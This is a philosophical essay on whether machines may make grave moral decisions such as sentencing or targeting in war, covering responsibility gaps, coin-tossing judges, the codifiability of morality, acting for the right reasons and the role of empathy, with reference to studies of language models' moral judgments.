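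Another possibility is that the car itself violated the pedestrian's right. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. On this view, the pedestrian's family would have a stronger claim than victims of bad luck usually have. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder or a charging tiger cannot be subject to a moral constraint and so cannot violate a right. Eggert thinks Thomson's view would probably require a new category of agent that can breach duties but cannot meaningfully fulfil them. She doubts this is compatible with the idea that only responsible agents are subject to moral constraints.

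Engineers might instead design the machine to act as though it had duties. Eggert calls this the moral room, after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a rulebook. In the moral room, he looks up which moral decision to give. Eggert objects that following the rulebook is not complying with a duty, because to comply with a duty, someone must know that morality constrains her and deliberately do what it requires instead of something else.

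The man in the room lacks "moral receptiveness". Someone who has it can perceive the moral features of a situation as such and reason about how they bear on each other, even in a situation unlike any she has met. She also wants to get the decision right and is troubled by the thought of getting it wrong. Eggert thinks that some decisions ought to be difficult. A mother who can save only one of her two children and finds the choice easy has missed something about it. Eggert suggests that a machine's lack of moral receptiveness may be a pro tanto reason against letting it decide whom to harm. She thinks this reason might be decisive in criminal sentencing but is irrelevant to sorting recycling.

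Eggert writes about narrow AI, which does a single task such as identifying targets. Language-model agents at least appear to reason about moral features, so the objection to them depends more on whether they desire to get things right. Semler thinks a being could have such a desire without feeling anything, and Véliz disagrees. Eggert also compares the machine to a psychopath, whom we would not appoint as a judge. But we would refuse partly because we expect a psychopath to judge badly or abuse the office, and assuming the machine is more accurate removes much of that worry.

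The puzzle is also less troubling in court than on the road. The state still owes the robber a just sentence after it installs a machine, just as a landlord still owes his tenants heating after he installs an automatic boiler. If the system gives the robber nine years when he deserved five, the state has violated his right, even if no official was careless, and he can complain to the state. He may still object that no moral agent weighed his case, and that objection would stand even if nine years was the correct sentence.

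### The responsibility gap

People may be able to complain about a machine's decision even when there is nobody to blame for it. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He was concerned with machines whose actions their manufacturers can neither foresee nor control. It is hard to hold a manufacturer responsible for what it could not control, so society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this to war in 2007, with a case discussed in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. A human pilot would face trial for a war crime, but it is unclear whether to try the programmer, the officer, the aircraft or nobody. On this argument,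 using the weapon is unjust because nobody will deserve punishment for what it does, and it is unjust to leave such grave wrongs unpunished.

Leveringhaus replies that people who deploy such a weapon know it may do things they cannot foresee, and that they can be responsible for imposing this risk on others. States can also pay for harm when the person who gave the orders is not to blame, as the United States did after an American sergeant left his base without permission and killed Afghan civilians. These replies assume there is an owner or a state to hold responsible, but *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an AI agent may go on operating after its owner has died, or behind anonymous shell companies. It proposes finding ways to hold the agent itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable. The Gradient's essay argues that future military robots could themselves deserve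 blame if they were able to respond to moral criticism and correct themselves. Responsibility gaps also arise without machines. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites work on groups that are responsible for an outcome although no individual member is, and few people think this is a reason to stop committees from making decisions. Eggert adds that if machines did less harm overall, it would seem "fetishistic" to prefer more harm just so that somebody could be held responsible. So if the machines are more accurate, the gap is at most a reason against using them that other considerations can outweigh.

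### Lotteries and coin-tossing judges

The first premise, which reserves grave decisions for moral agents, also has a problem, because a lottery can settle such decisions fairly. Suppose a hospital has one liver and two patients who will die without it. They are equally ill, are equally likely to recover and have waited equally long, so the doctors draw lots. The procedure is fair, though no agent picks who lives. Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, names equal claims to something indivisible as one of the main justifications for lotteries, and notes that American judges tolerate lotteries even in matters of life and death. Someone challenged the 1969 draft lottery for the Vietnam War on the ground that it was not random enough.

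A defender of the first premise can say that moral agents did decide, because the doctors chose to draw lots. As Samaha points out, somebody always has to decide whether to use a lottery and whom to include. But a moral agent also decided to install the sentencing system, so this defence would permit the system too. It would even permit a judge to toss a coin, which Samaha counts among the most serious forms of judicial misconduct.

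The English judge Lord Justice Diplock said in 1964 that a judge "must not spin a coin or consult an astrologer", according to *Weird cases* (2014) from the London solicitors' association LCCSA. Judges have tossed coins anyway. Alan Friess, a criminal court judge in New York, let a pickpocket toss a coin to decide whether he would get thirty days in jail (heads) or twenty (tails). The coin came up tails, and Time magazine reported a minor furor.

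In Virginia, Judge James Michael Shull twice tossed a coin in court to decide which of two parents would get the preferred part of a holiday visit. The state's Supreme Court removed him from office in 2007 for this and for conduct it considered even worse, making a woman in another case lower her trousers in court to show him a wound. Writing for the court in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*, Keenan (2007) condemned the coin toss because it denigrated the parents and suggested that courts subject people to games of chance instead of deciding on the evidence and the law. Shull had pointed out that neither parent objected, though he later conceded that the toss was wrong.

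The hospital's lottery settles who lives, while the judges' coins settled ten days in jail and part of a holiday, so the stakes cannot explain why the lottery is fair and the coins are not. One difference is that only one patient can have the liver, however long the doctors deliberate, whereas nobody had to serve the extra ten days in the Friess case. If twenty days were enough, heads would have kept the pickpocket in jail ten days longer than necessary, and if he deserved thirty, tails let him off too lightly.

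Shull's case is closer to the hospital's, because the parents could not both have the preferred part of the holiday. But the doctors drew lots only after comparing the patients and finding no reason to favor any of them. The court faulted Shull because a coin toss ignores the evidence. If he had heard the evidence, found the parents' claims evenly balanced and told them so, the toss would be much easier to defend. Samaha still thinks a flat ban may be best for fallible judges, which makes sense if they are prone to mistake hard cases for tied ones.

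Chance plays a larger part in courts than the ban suggests. American courts assign cases to judges by lottery hundreds of thousands of times a year, and Samaha argues that this effectively randomises some outcomes, because judges differ in competence and ideology. If one judge would give the robber five years and another nine, the lottery decides whether he serves the extra four. Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025) describes a model by Alvaro Sandroni and Leo Katz in which judges' decisions can look like coin flips even in a healthy legal system, because only the most evenly balanced cases go to trial. But the robber can ask whichever judge he gets to explain his sentence, and she must answer from the evidence, whereas Friess could have given the pickpocket no reason except the result of a coin toss.

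So it can be fair to leave an outcome to chance when someone has weighed the competing claims, found them equal, and cannot satisfy them all. The weapon's choice among the five soldiers may be similar. If there was no reason to strike one man rather than another, the man it kills cannot complain that it should have struck his neighbour, though he may have other complaints about being killed by a machine. The prison sentence is different, because there are still reasons for a longer or shorter term. The first premise is therefore more plausible if narrowed to the claim that when moral reasons bear on which outcome a person should get, a moral agent must weigh them.

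The example of the coin-tossing judges does not prove even this. Tossing a coin is unacceptable in court because the result does not depend on the evidence or the law, whereas the sentencing system takes account of both and, by assumption, errs less often than a judge. If the robber objects that no moral agent weighed his case, he has to explain what is missing when a machine takes account of his brother's illness and reaches the sentence a good judge would have chosen.

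## Acting for moral reasons and taking up new ones

The robber can say that the machine took account of his brother's illness only because somebody had told it to look for sick relatives, and that it would have missed a reason nobody had foreseen. He can also say that even if a machine missed nothing, his brother's need would not be its reason for shortening the sentence, because it does not care about that need. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) made both arguments about autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They had in mind narrow machines that could pick out targets but not play chess or hold a conversation.

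### Whether morality fits into rules

A blog post on the paper, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), sets out the argument from uncodifiability like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, which means reducing it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgment.

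Purves and his co-authors mainly support premise 2. They cite the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979, as Véliz did later, that however subtle a moral code was, we would keep finding cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong. For example, a rule might require people to return what they borrow, but following it seems wrong when a neighbour comes to collect his axe, drunk and shouting about his wife. We could add an exception for drunk and angry owners, but such an owner might need his axe to break down the door of a burning shed. Jonathan Dancy goes further and thinks that good moral judgment doesn't rest on general principles at all, because the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another. The fact that everyone will laugh is usually a reason to tell a joke, but if the joke is about a boy's stammer, the laughter makes it worse.

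Even philosophers who favour moral rules accept part of this. Brad Hooker, who thinks we should follow the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, grants that it can take sensitivity and imagination to see whether a rule applies. The law of war forbids shooting a soldier who is surrendering, but someone has to judge whether a man with one hand up and a rifle in the other is surrendering. Hooker's point is weaker than McDowell's, because a complete list of rules could exist even if applying it required good judgment.

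### A release rule with three items

A simple scoring rule shows how a machine can miss a decisive reason. Suppose a prison decides on early release by adding up points: two for each earlier conviction, three if the prisoner is under 25, and one for each breach of prison rules in the past year. The prison releases anyone with five points or fewer. A man of forty with two earlier convictions and two breaches has 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 points, so he stays in prison. But last week he had a stroke that left him paralysed, and he can no longer hurt anyone. His score is still six because it depends only on the three listed features, and counting his convictions more carefully won't change that.

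The prison can add a fourth item that subtracts six points for paralysis. The man scores zero and goes home. The next prisoner has the same record and the same paralysis, but he committed his crimes by phoning his nephews and ordering them to beat up witnesses. He also scores zero, so the prison releases him, although he can still give orders. Paralysis was a good reason to release the first man only because it made him harmless.

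A good parole officer would have handled both cases by using the three abilities Semler distinguishes. She would notice the stroke although no form covers it, count it as a reason for release if it made the man harmless, and revise the decision because of it. An officer can have some of these abilities without the others. One who never opens the doctor's letter doesn't notice the stroke. One who reads the letter but thinks only of the medical bills notices the stroke without counting it as a reason for release. One who agrees that it is a reason but won't reopen the file after signing the refusal fails to revise the decision. The scoring rule has none of these abilities. The officials who amend it have all three, but they use them only after refusing the first man.

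A machine can lack these abilities and still make fewer mistakes than a person. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins explain how in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* by distinguishing empirical, moral and practical mistakes. A soldier makes an empirical mistake if he takes a camera for a gun, a moral mistake if he sees everything correctly but weighs it wrongly, and a practical mistake if he knows what to do but fires a moment too late. A machine might make so few empirical and practical mistakes that it did better overall, even if it was worse on moral ones. In an example from Philosophical Disquisitions, a soldier with sound moral judgment picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment does so 5 percent of the time.

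The argument from uncodifiability gives us no reason to prefer soldiers who attack two hundred wrong targets to machines that attack fifty. It does give us some idea of who the fifty are likely to be. A tired soldier can make a mistake about anyone, but a machine following a rule makes its moral mistakes about people whose situation the rule's writers did not foresee, and every copy of the machine will make the same mistake about them. That is unfair, but it is hard to believe that the unfairness could justify attacking another hundred and fifty wrong targets.

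### Machines that take in any reason put into words

Philosophical Disquisitions objected in 2015 that premise 1 overlooks machine learning. Programmers don't have to state any moral principles if the system can infer its own from a large number of cases. Machine learning would not have helped the paralysed man if the system learned from the same three features, because it can't learn about strokes from cases that don't record them. But language models don't have this limit. The court can enter a doctor's letter or a plea in the robber's own words, and the model can respond to details that nobody listed as features in advance.

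This exposes an ambiguity in "codify". A language model is still a program that runs on billions of numbers set in training. If codifying morality means writing out principles that a person could read and apply, McDowell may well be right that nobody can do it, but then premise 1 is false, because a machine need not work from such principles. If it means capturing moral judgment in any program at all, premise 1 is trivially true, but McDowell's point no longer supports premise 2, since it concerns rules that people write. Purves and his co-authors also cite Hubert Dreyfus, who held that no list of instructions could replicate the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. That is harder to believe now that programs can discuss moral problems that are new to them.

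How well a machine can notice new reasons, take them into account and revise its decisions is now largely an empirical question. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six leading language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than ordinary people on the short dilemmas researchers usually use, in which the morally relevant features are obvious. But when the researchers wrote new scenarios that buried those features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. A sentencing file of several hundred pages also buries relevant details. If the robber's brother appears in one line of a social worker's report, the model has to notice that the line matters before it can take it into account.

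Irrelevant wording can also change a model's verdict. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave models and 474 people moral dilemmas and varied the wording of the question. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice flipped with the wording, while the people showed no such bias. For example, a nurse might ask such a model whether to report a colleague's theft and get the answer "no", then ask whether to keep quiet about it and get "no" again. The bias reappeared with everyday dilemmas from Reddit, which the researchers also put to 491 people. They compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused the bias. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and newer ones may do better. But a model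 whose verdict flips with the wording is not responding only to the reasons in the case, even if its explanation sounds good.

Training can affect how far good behaviour carries over to new cases. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its results on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although advising someone is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents that explain how Anthropic wants Claude to act, and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. McDowell would not be surprised that training on cases alone carried over poorly,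 because it resembles adding exceptions to the release rule, which fixes only the cases someone has thought of.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how its models work internally, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for the team that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave well, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This matters here because tests are unlikely to cover a reason that nobody foresaw.

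### Giving a reason and being moved by it

A model can write that it shortened the robber's sentence because his brother was ill when the illness made no difference to the sentence. People do this too, as when a town council that wants to sell a library's site says it is closing the library because few people borrow books. To find out whether a reason affected a decision, we can remove the reason and leave everything else the same. If the court deletes the brother from the file and the sentence rises from seven years to nine, his illness had shortened it, but if the sentence stays at seven, the illness had no such effect.

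But something can make a difference to a decision without counting as a reason in it. Paralysis makes a difference to the amended release rule's verdict, but the rule fails the harder test of the man with the phone because it responds to paralysis even when that doesn't make him harmless. If a system handled many such cases well, including strange ones, we would have much the same evidence that it was tracking the reason as we have for a colleague.

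In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks argues that making a moral judgment requires being able to step back from any motive or theory and ask whether it would be right to act on it. A machine that has only learned to predict people's moral verdicts doesn't do this. It copies imperfect people at one time and place, so if it had learned from a society that kept women in subservient roles, it would have approved of those roles. Sparks sees no reason to think that a machine capable of moral judgment is impossible, but thinks we don't yet know how to build one.

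This describes moral thinking at its best well, but requiring it in every decision would be too much. A judge may pass a hundred sentences in line with local practice without asking whether the practice is right. We want her to be able to ask that question when a case calls for it. Applying the same standard to a machine would mean checking whether it ever departs from the usual verdict for a good reason, as well as whether it usually agrees with good judges.

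### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

The second argument, from right reasons, would apply even to a machine that passed all of these tests. Purves and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument that morality is codifiable and that the machine does the right thing. They object that it still would not act for the right reasons, because it would not act for reasons at all. On one common account, acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire, and on another it requires taking some consideration to count in favour of the act. They think that AI can meet neither requirement, though Semler's robot, which has desires it doesn't feel, would be a counterexample if such a robot is possible.

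They use two imaginary soldiers to show that reasons matter even when the conduct is correct. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, describes the first as fighting in a just war, such as a war of self-defence, because he has a vile hatred of the enemy. He kills scores of enemy soldiers and keeps to the rules of war, but he kills out of hatred, not from a sense of duty or with regret that the killing is necessary.

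Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the other case, that of a sociopath who is completely unmoved by the harm he causes. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't treat the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. When an aggressive neighbouring state invades his country, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and goes eagerly to war. He too kills scores of enemy soldiers. He attacks only combatants and uses no more force than the rules allow, though not for moral reasons. He is good at his job because the killing doesn't trouble him.

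If it is wrong to send these men to war although they break no rules, Purves and his co-authors think the explanation must lie in their reasons. The racist has the wrong reasons, and the sociopath has no moral ones. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath, so there is something wrong with deploying it too. They acknowledge that some sociopaths get into every army, but distinguish expecting a few to slip through from adopting a national policy of recruiting large numbers of them. Replacing an army's infantry with autonomous weapons would resemble such a policy.

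There are other explanations for our unease about the sociopath. We expect a man who is indifferent to killing to break the rules as soon as someone orders him to, and it is hard to set this expectation aside for the sake of the example. The same problem arose with Eggert's comparison of the machine to a psychopathic judge. We may also think badly of the sociopath as a person, which is compatible with thinking he did nothing wrong in the war.

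Purves and his co-authors claim only a pro tanto reason against autonomous weapons. They call it strong but say other considerations could outweigh it, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers.

### The killer's motive and the target's liability

Some people hold a target-centred view, on which whether a killing is permissible depends on the person killed and not on the killer's motives. The main question is whether the target is liable to attack, meaning that he has lost his right against it, for instance by joining an invasion. On an agent-centred view, the killer's reasons matter as well. Suppose a woman kills a man because he is strangling her and she has no other way to survive. She had hated him for years and was glad of the chance, but few people would conclude that she should have let him strangle her. If the racist soldier's victims were invaders who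 were liable to attack, it is natural to judge his killings in the same way, however much we dislike him.

Purves and his co-authors borrow an example to argue that motives matter. A man who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up acts generously, but if he gives them to make her boyfriend jealous, he acts spitefully. His purpose changes what kind of act it is, but giving her flowers is permissible either way, so the example doesn't show that a bad motive makes a permissible act impermissible. It fits better with the idea that motives determine how much credit someone deserves. A weapon deserves no credit for sparing a child, but that doesn't make it wrong to use one.

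They also appeal to just war theory, which concerns when war is permissible and how soldiers may fight it. The theory requires a right intention for going to war, and Augustine and Thomas Aquinas cared about the soldier's intentions as well. Dombrovszki replies that the requirement plausibly binds only the leaders who start the war and give the orders. Robillard (2018) offers another reply in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, which takes the tool view. As Skerker and colleagues summarise it, the people who programmed the weapon are responsible for the deaths. If either reply is right, it may be enough that the people behind the weapon have good reasons.

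This works better for the officer than for the court, since the legislature's reasons for setting a sentencing range don't determine the robber's term within it. Motives also seem to matter more in court. If a judge chose seven years because she disliked the robber's accent, he would have a serious complaint, even if seven years was a fair term. He could not make that complaint about the machine, because it has no dislikes.

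### No right reasons and no wrong ones either

Skerker and colleagues, two of whom had helped to devise the argument from right reasons, later conceded that it "cuts both ways". An autonomous weapon cannot act for the wrong reasons either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour the weapon. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that this concern favours the weapon even if most soldiers have good motives. Suppose ninety soldiers in a hundred fight to protect their country and ten because they enjoy killing. Replacing them all with machines would remove the good motives along with the bad. Young thinks this is morally preferable, because regular troops are only likely to act for the right reasons, whereas the machines are certain not to act for the wrong ones. Considering reasons alone, only ideal troops would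 be better than the machines, and even then the machines might be preferable if they saved more lives.

Young's conclusion depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. If it were nearly as bad as killing out of cruelty, a hundred machines would be worse than ninety decent soldiers and ten cruel ones. The example of the sociopath is meant to show that acting for no moral reason is bad in itself, but many people will find him less disturbing than the racist, which suggests that a missing motive is less bad than a hateful one.

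Skerker and colleagues reply that what matters is the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not the soldier exercises it. All hundred soldiers could have acted for moral reasons, including a reason to hold their fire, and the machines could not. They argue that this capacity matters because soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to enemies capable of having duties.

This answers Young, but it gives up the objection to the racist soldier. He can act for moral reasons and doesn't, so if only the capacity matters, he meets the requirement just as the decent soldiers do. The sociopath still fails it because he lacks the capacity. The objection to the machine also no longer concerns the motive behind a particular killing. It now depends on whether the target has a claim to be attacked only by a being capable of duties.

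### Landmines, cars and an empty battlefield

An ordinary landmine explodes under anyone who steps on it. Suppose an engineer adds sensors so that it lets children and farmers pass and explodes only under enemy soldiers. The argument from right reasons counts against this smart mine, because it chooses its targets without the right reasons, but not against the ordinary mine, which makes no choice. Purves and colleagues accept this consequence. They reply that their objection is only one among others, and that the smart mine would be morally better in another respect because it distinguishes soldiers from civilians. They can therefore still recommend it.

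It is still odd that there should be any objection to the smart mine to outweigh. A soldier killed by the smart mine is no worse off than one killed by a blind mine, and it is hard to see how adding sensors wronged him. Purves and his co-authors could say that good reasons are needed only when there is a choice to make. An employer with three applicants should have a reason for hiring one over the others, while an employer with one applicant has nobody to compare. But the fact that children are not soldiers gave the engineer an excellent reason for the choice that the smart mine makes.

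Driverless cars raise a similar difficulty, since a car that cannot avoid a crash may have to steer towards one person or another. Purves and his co-authors answer that people build cars for peaceful purposes and that cars would make such choices rarely, whereas weapons would make them all the time. If this distinction fails, they are willing to set a high bar for cars too. Dombrovszki objects that enemy combatants are legitimate targets, so the comparison should count only accidental killings of other people, which leaves little difference between weapons and cars. This objection assumes the target-centred view. Someone who thinks it matters why a soldier dies, even when he is a legitimate target, will count his death too.

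Madock imagines a war that nations have agreed to fight entirely with machines, in a zone without civilians, so that nobody suffers or dies. Madock thinks this war would plainly be permissible, and that the argument from right reasons must be mistaken because it would forbid such a war. But Purves and his co-authors object to machines deciding whether people live or die. Machines that only wreck each other make no such decisions, so the objection does not apply to this war.

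## Empathy and its part in moral judgment

The sociopathic soldier can tell that a wounded man is in pain, but the pain doesn't trouble him. Whether he lacks empathy depends on what the word means, and psychologists use it in several senses. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Davis complains that everybody has a different definition.

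Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feeling, usually something similar. Sympathetic concern is caring how things go for the other person and wanting them to go better.

Suppose a man on a plane is terrified of flying. The stranger beside him notices and sells him a sugar pill for fifty dollars, claiming it is a sedative. The stranger has cognitive empathy but not affective empathy or sympathetic concern. The man's small daughter feels her stomach tighten when he grips the armrest, though she doesn't know what is frightening him. She has a simple form of affective empathy that psychologists call emotional contagion. The flight attendant has sympathetic concern. She feels no fear after twenty years of flying, but she wants him to feel better and sits with him until the plane has taken off.

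Some writers draw these lines differently. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, counts both contagion and concern as forms of affective empathy. *Empathy Skills and Habits* reserves "empathy" for people who both take the other's perspective and share the feeling, which would exclude the daughter. Older books call all of this "sympathy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English only in 1909.

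### Hume, Smith and Kant

People who say that morality depends on empathy may mean that nobody can become a moral agent without it, that a moral agent needs it to know what is right in a particular case, or that she needs it to be moved to do what she knows is right. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a surgeon may have needed empathy as a child to become a moral agent, but she may now see what her patients need, and do it, without feeling empathy for them.

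The claim about becoming a moral agent goes back to David Hume and Adam Smith. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume described how one person's feelings spread to another. I see your tears and form an idea of your sadness, and the idea becomes so vivid that it turns into sadness in me. Because I share other people's pleasures and pains, I come to approve of kindness, which tends to please people, and to disapprove of cruelty. Without this mechanism, I might know that cruelty hurts people but would have no reason to condemn it.

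Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), put more weight on imagination. We imagine ourselves in another person's situation and feel what we would feel there, so we can pity a madman who is laughing and singing. We approve of someone's anger if we find we would share it in his place. We learn to judge our own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it.

Immanuel Kant thought that reason makes someone a moral agent. A moral agent acts on principles that she could want everyone to follow, and she follows them because she ought to. As Bollard explains, Kant thought that helping someone purely out of compassion could be right but had no moral worth. He still thought we should cultivate compassion, and should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare ourselves painful feelings, because compassion can get us to do what the thought of duty alone might not.

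If Hume and Smith are right about all possible moral agents, not only humans, then a machine without feelings cannot be one. Véliz similarly requires that a moral agent have felt pain, but sharing other people's pain takes more than having felt one's own.

### Kennett on psychopaths and autistic people

One way to test the claim about becoming a moral agent is to look at people who lack empathy, such as psychopaths. Clinicians identify them with a checklist that covers callousness, lack of remorse and manipulation, as well as impulsiveness and a failure to keep to realistic goals. Bollard mentions Pete, a seventeen-year-old psychopath who refused to fetch some things from the shops when his mother, who was ill and visibly in pain, asked him to.

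Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, compared psychopaths with autistic people. The argument, as Bollard sets it out, runs like this:

1. Psychopaths are amoral, and the usual explanation is that they lack empathy.
2. Autistic people lack empathy too.
3. But autistic people are not amoral.
4. So a lack of empathy does not explain why psychopaths are amoral.

Kennett's own explanation is that psychopaths do not care about reasons. Many autistic people do care, and try to work out what they ought to do even when other people's feelings confuse them. Jim Sinclair, who is autistic, described meeting someone who was sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, and eventually worked out that the person needed to be touched. Kennett takes this as a sign of explicit concern to do the right thing, and concludes that the evidence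 favours Kant over Hume.

Bollard objects that premise 2 ignores the difference between cognitive empathy, which is recognizing what others think and feel, and affective empathy, which is responding emotionally to their feelings. In one experiment, autistic participants were worse than others at telling from photographs what people were feeling, but once the researchers told them the answer, they responded as emotionally as everyone else. In another, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. The autistic children were less likely to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough that they did, they reacted emotionally and offered comfort as often as the other children. Psychopaths show the opposite pattern. Twenty-five psychopaths did as well as twenty-five other people at inferring what characters in stories were thinking, but psychopaths have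 unusually weak bodily reactions to signs of distress.

This is a good objection to Kennett's argument, because a defender of Hume can then say that affective empathy explains the moral difference between the two groups. Bollard also doubts that Sinclair's story shows a Kantian concern for duty. Sinclair may have wanted to do what people normally do, or the tears may have prompted a wish to comfort the person.

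But Bollard's evidence doesn't show that moral agency requires affective empathy either, because psychopaths lack more than that. *Moral unreason* (Maibom, 2005) proposes that their practical reason is also impaired, so those who base morality on reason can explain psychopaths' failings as well as those who base it on feeling can. Pete might have stayed at home because his mother's pain did not move him, or because he was bad at acting on any reason that did not promise something he wanted at that moment. A cleaner test would need someone who feels nothing for others but plans well, controls her impulses and cares about doing what she ought to do, and neither group fits that description.

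### Whether psychopaths know the rules

If people need empathy to know what is right, psychopaths should make unusual moral judgments. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a correlation of only 0.14 between psychopathy and atypical moral judgment. This means that psychopathy is associated with about 2 percent of the variation in people's judgments (0.14 squared). Even this may be too high, since the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, although the difference was not statistically significant.

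The average correlation was small, but correlations in individual samples ranged from −0.41 to 0.67. Many participants were students or members of the public who filled in a personality questionnaire, so a weak result among them may not tell us much about people like Pete. Many of the studies also asked whether to kill one person to save several, and Marshall and colleagues coded "yes" as the atypical answer. But many philosophers think "yes" is correct, so giving that answer doesn't show that a psychopath is ignorant of morality.

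Another test asks people to tell moral rules from conventional ones. Most children think that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave a version of this test to 109 prisoners in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. However, *Psychopaths and blame* points out that the researchers had told the prisoners that exactly half the acts belonged in each category, which made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54 percent of the variation in the answers, and prisoners with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse. Some prisoners may have been intelligent enough to work out which acts other people call wrong without seeing for themselves why those acts were wrong.

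Psychopathic traits may affect what people do more than what they judge to be right. In a study of French students by Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, those with many such traits judged dilemmas much as others did but differed in what they would choose to do. Marshall and colleagues likewise think the simplest explanation of their results may be that psychopaths understand morality but don't care about it. However, an online study described in *Beyond Trolleyology* suggests that psychopathic people differ both in their own standards and in their grasp of what society considers acceptable. Overall, the evidence better supports the claim that people need empathy to be motivated to do what is right than the claim that they need it to know what is right.

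### The case against relying on empathy

Empathy can also lead people to do wrong. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares it to a spotlight, which shows one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. We feel more for people who are near us and similar to us, and more for one child whose name and face we know than for a thousand children we know only as a statistic.

Daniel Batson and colleagues demonstrated this in an experiment published in 1995. Participants listened to an interview with Sheri, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was on a charity's waiting list for help to make the rest of her life more comfortable. The researchers asked some participants to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt. Everyone could then move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the help more or had waited longer. Those children were presumably suffering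 too, but participants heard no interviews with them. Of the participants asked to stay objective, 33 percent moved Sheri up, compared with 73 percent of those asked to imagine her feelings.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in 2011 that we don't need empathy to make moral judgments. I can think cheating on taxes is wrong without picturing a victim, and if somebody steals my bicycle, I condemn the theft without empathising with myself. Prinz also thinks that anger at injustice moves people to act more reliably than empathy does. The tax and bicycle cases are good counterexamples to the view that every moral judgment involves empathy at the moment it is made. They are weaker against Hume, who could say that I learned to disapprove of theft by sympathising with people who had lost things.

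Defenders of empathy reply that people can train and correct it. Hume had already noticed that we sympathise more with our neighbours than with strangers, and thought we correct for this by taking a more general point of view, much as we know that a distant house is bigger than it looks. Before deciding, Batson's participants could have imagined how the other children on the list felt.

On this reply, empathy is a source of information, not a verdict. Bollard draws on the philosopher Barbara Herman, who points out that a principle of helping people in need does not identify who is in need. Suppose a social worker visits an old man who says he is happy to move into a care home. Something in his voice makes her uneasy, so she asks again and learns that the home won't take his dog. Her unease didn't settle where he should live, but without it she would have accepted his first answer and left.

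This is a good reason for social workers to have empathy. But someone without it could also have found out about the dog in this case, since a form with a question about pets would have revealed it. Bollard also describes how Temple Grandin, who is autistic, built a mental library of scenes, like videotapes, of how people behave in different situations, and replayed them to predict what others would do. Grandin had to work out slowly what most people pick up at once. But if the result is the same, the information matters more than how the person got it.

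### Replies that machines write

Language models have learned from far more text than any person has, and people often find their responses more empathic than those written by humans. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) cite a review in which all 19 measured effects favoured AI, by about half a standard deviation on average.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared how a version of GPT-4 and trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line replied to the same short accounts of good and bad experiences. Raters who didn't know who had written each reply scored the AI replies 0.83 points higher for compassion on a five-point scale. Among raters who did know, the AI's lead was 0.38 points. All the raters were judging replies to someone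 else's story, rather than needing comfort themselves.

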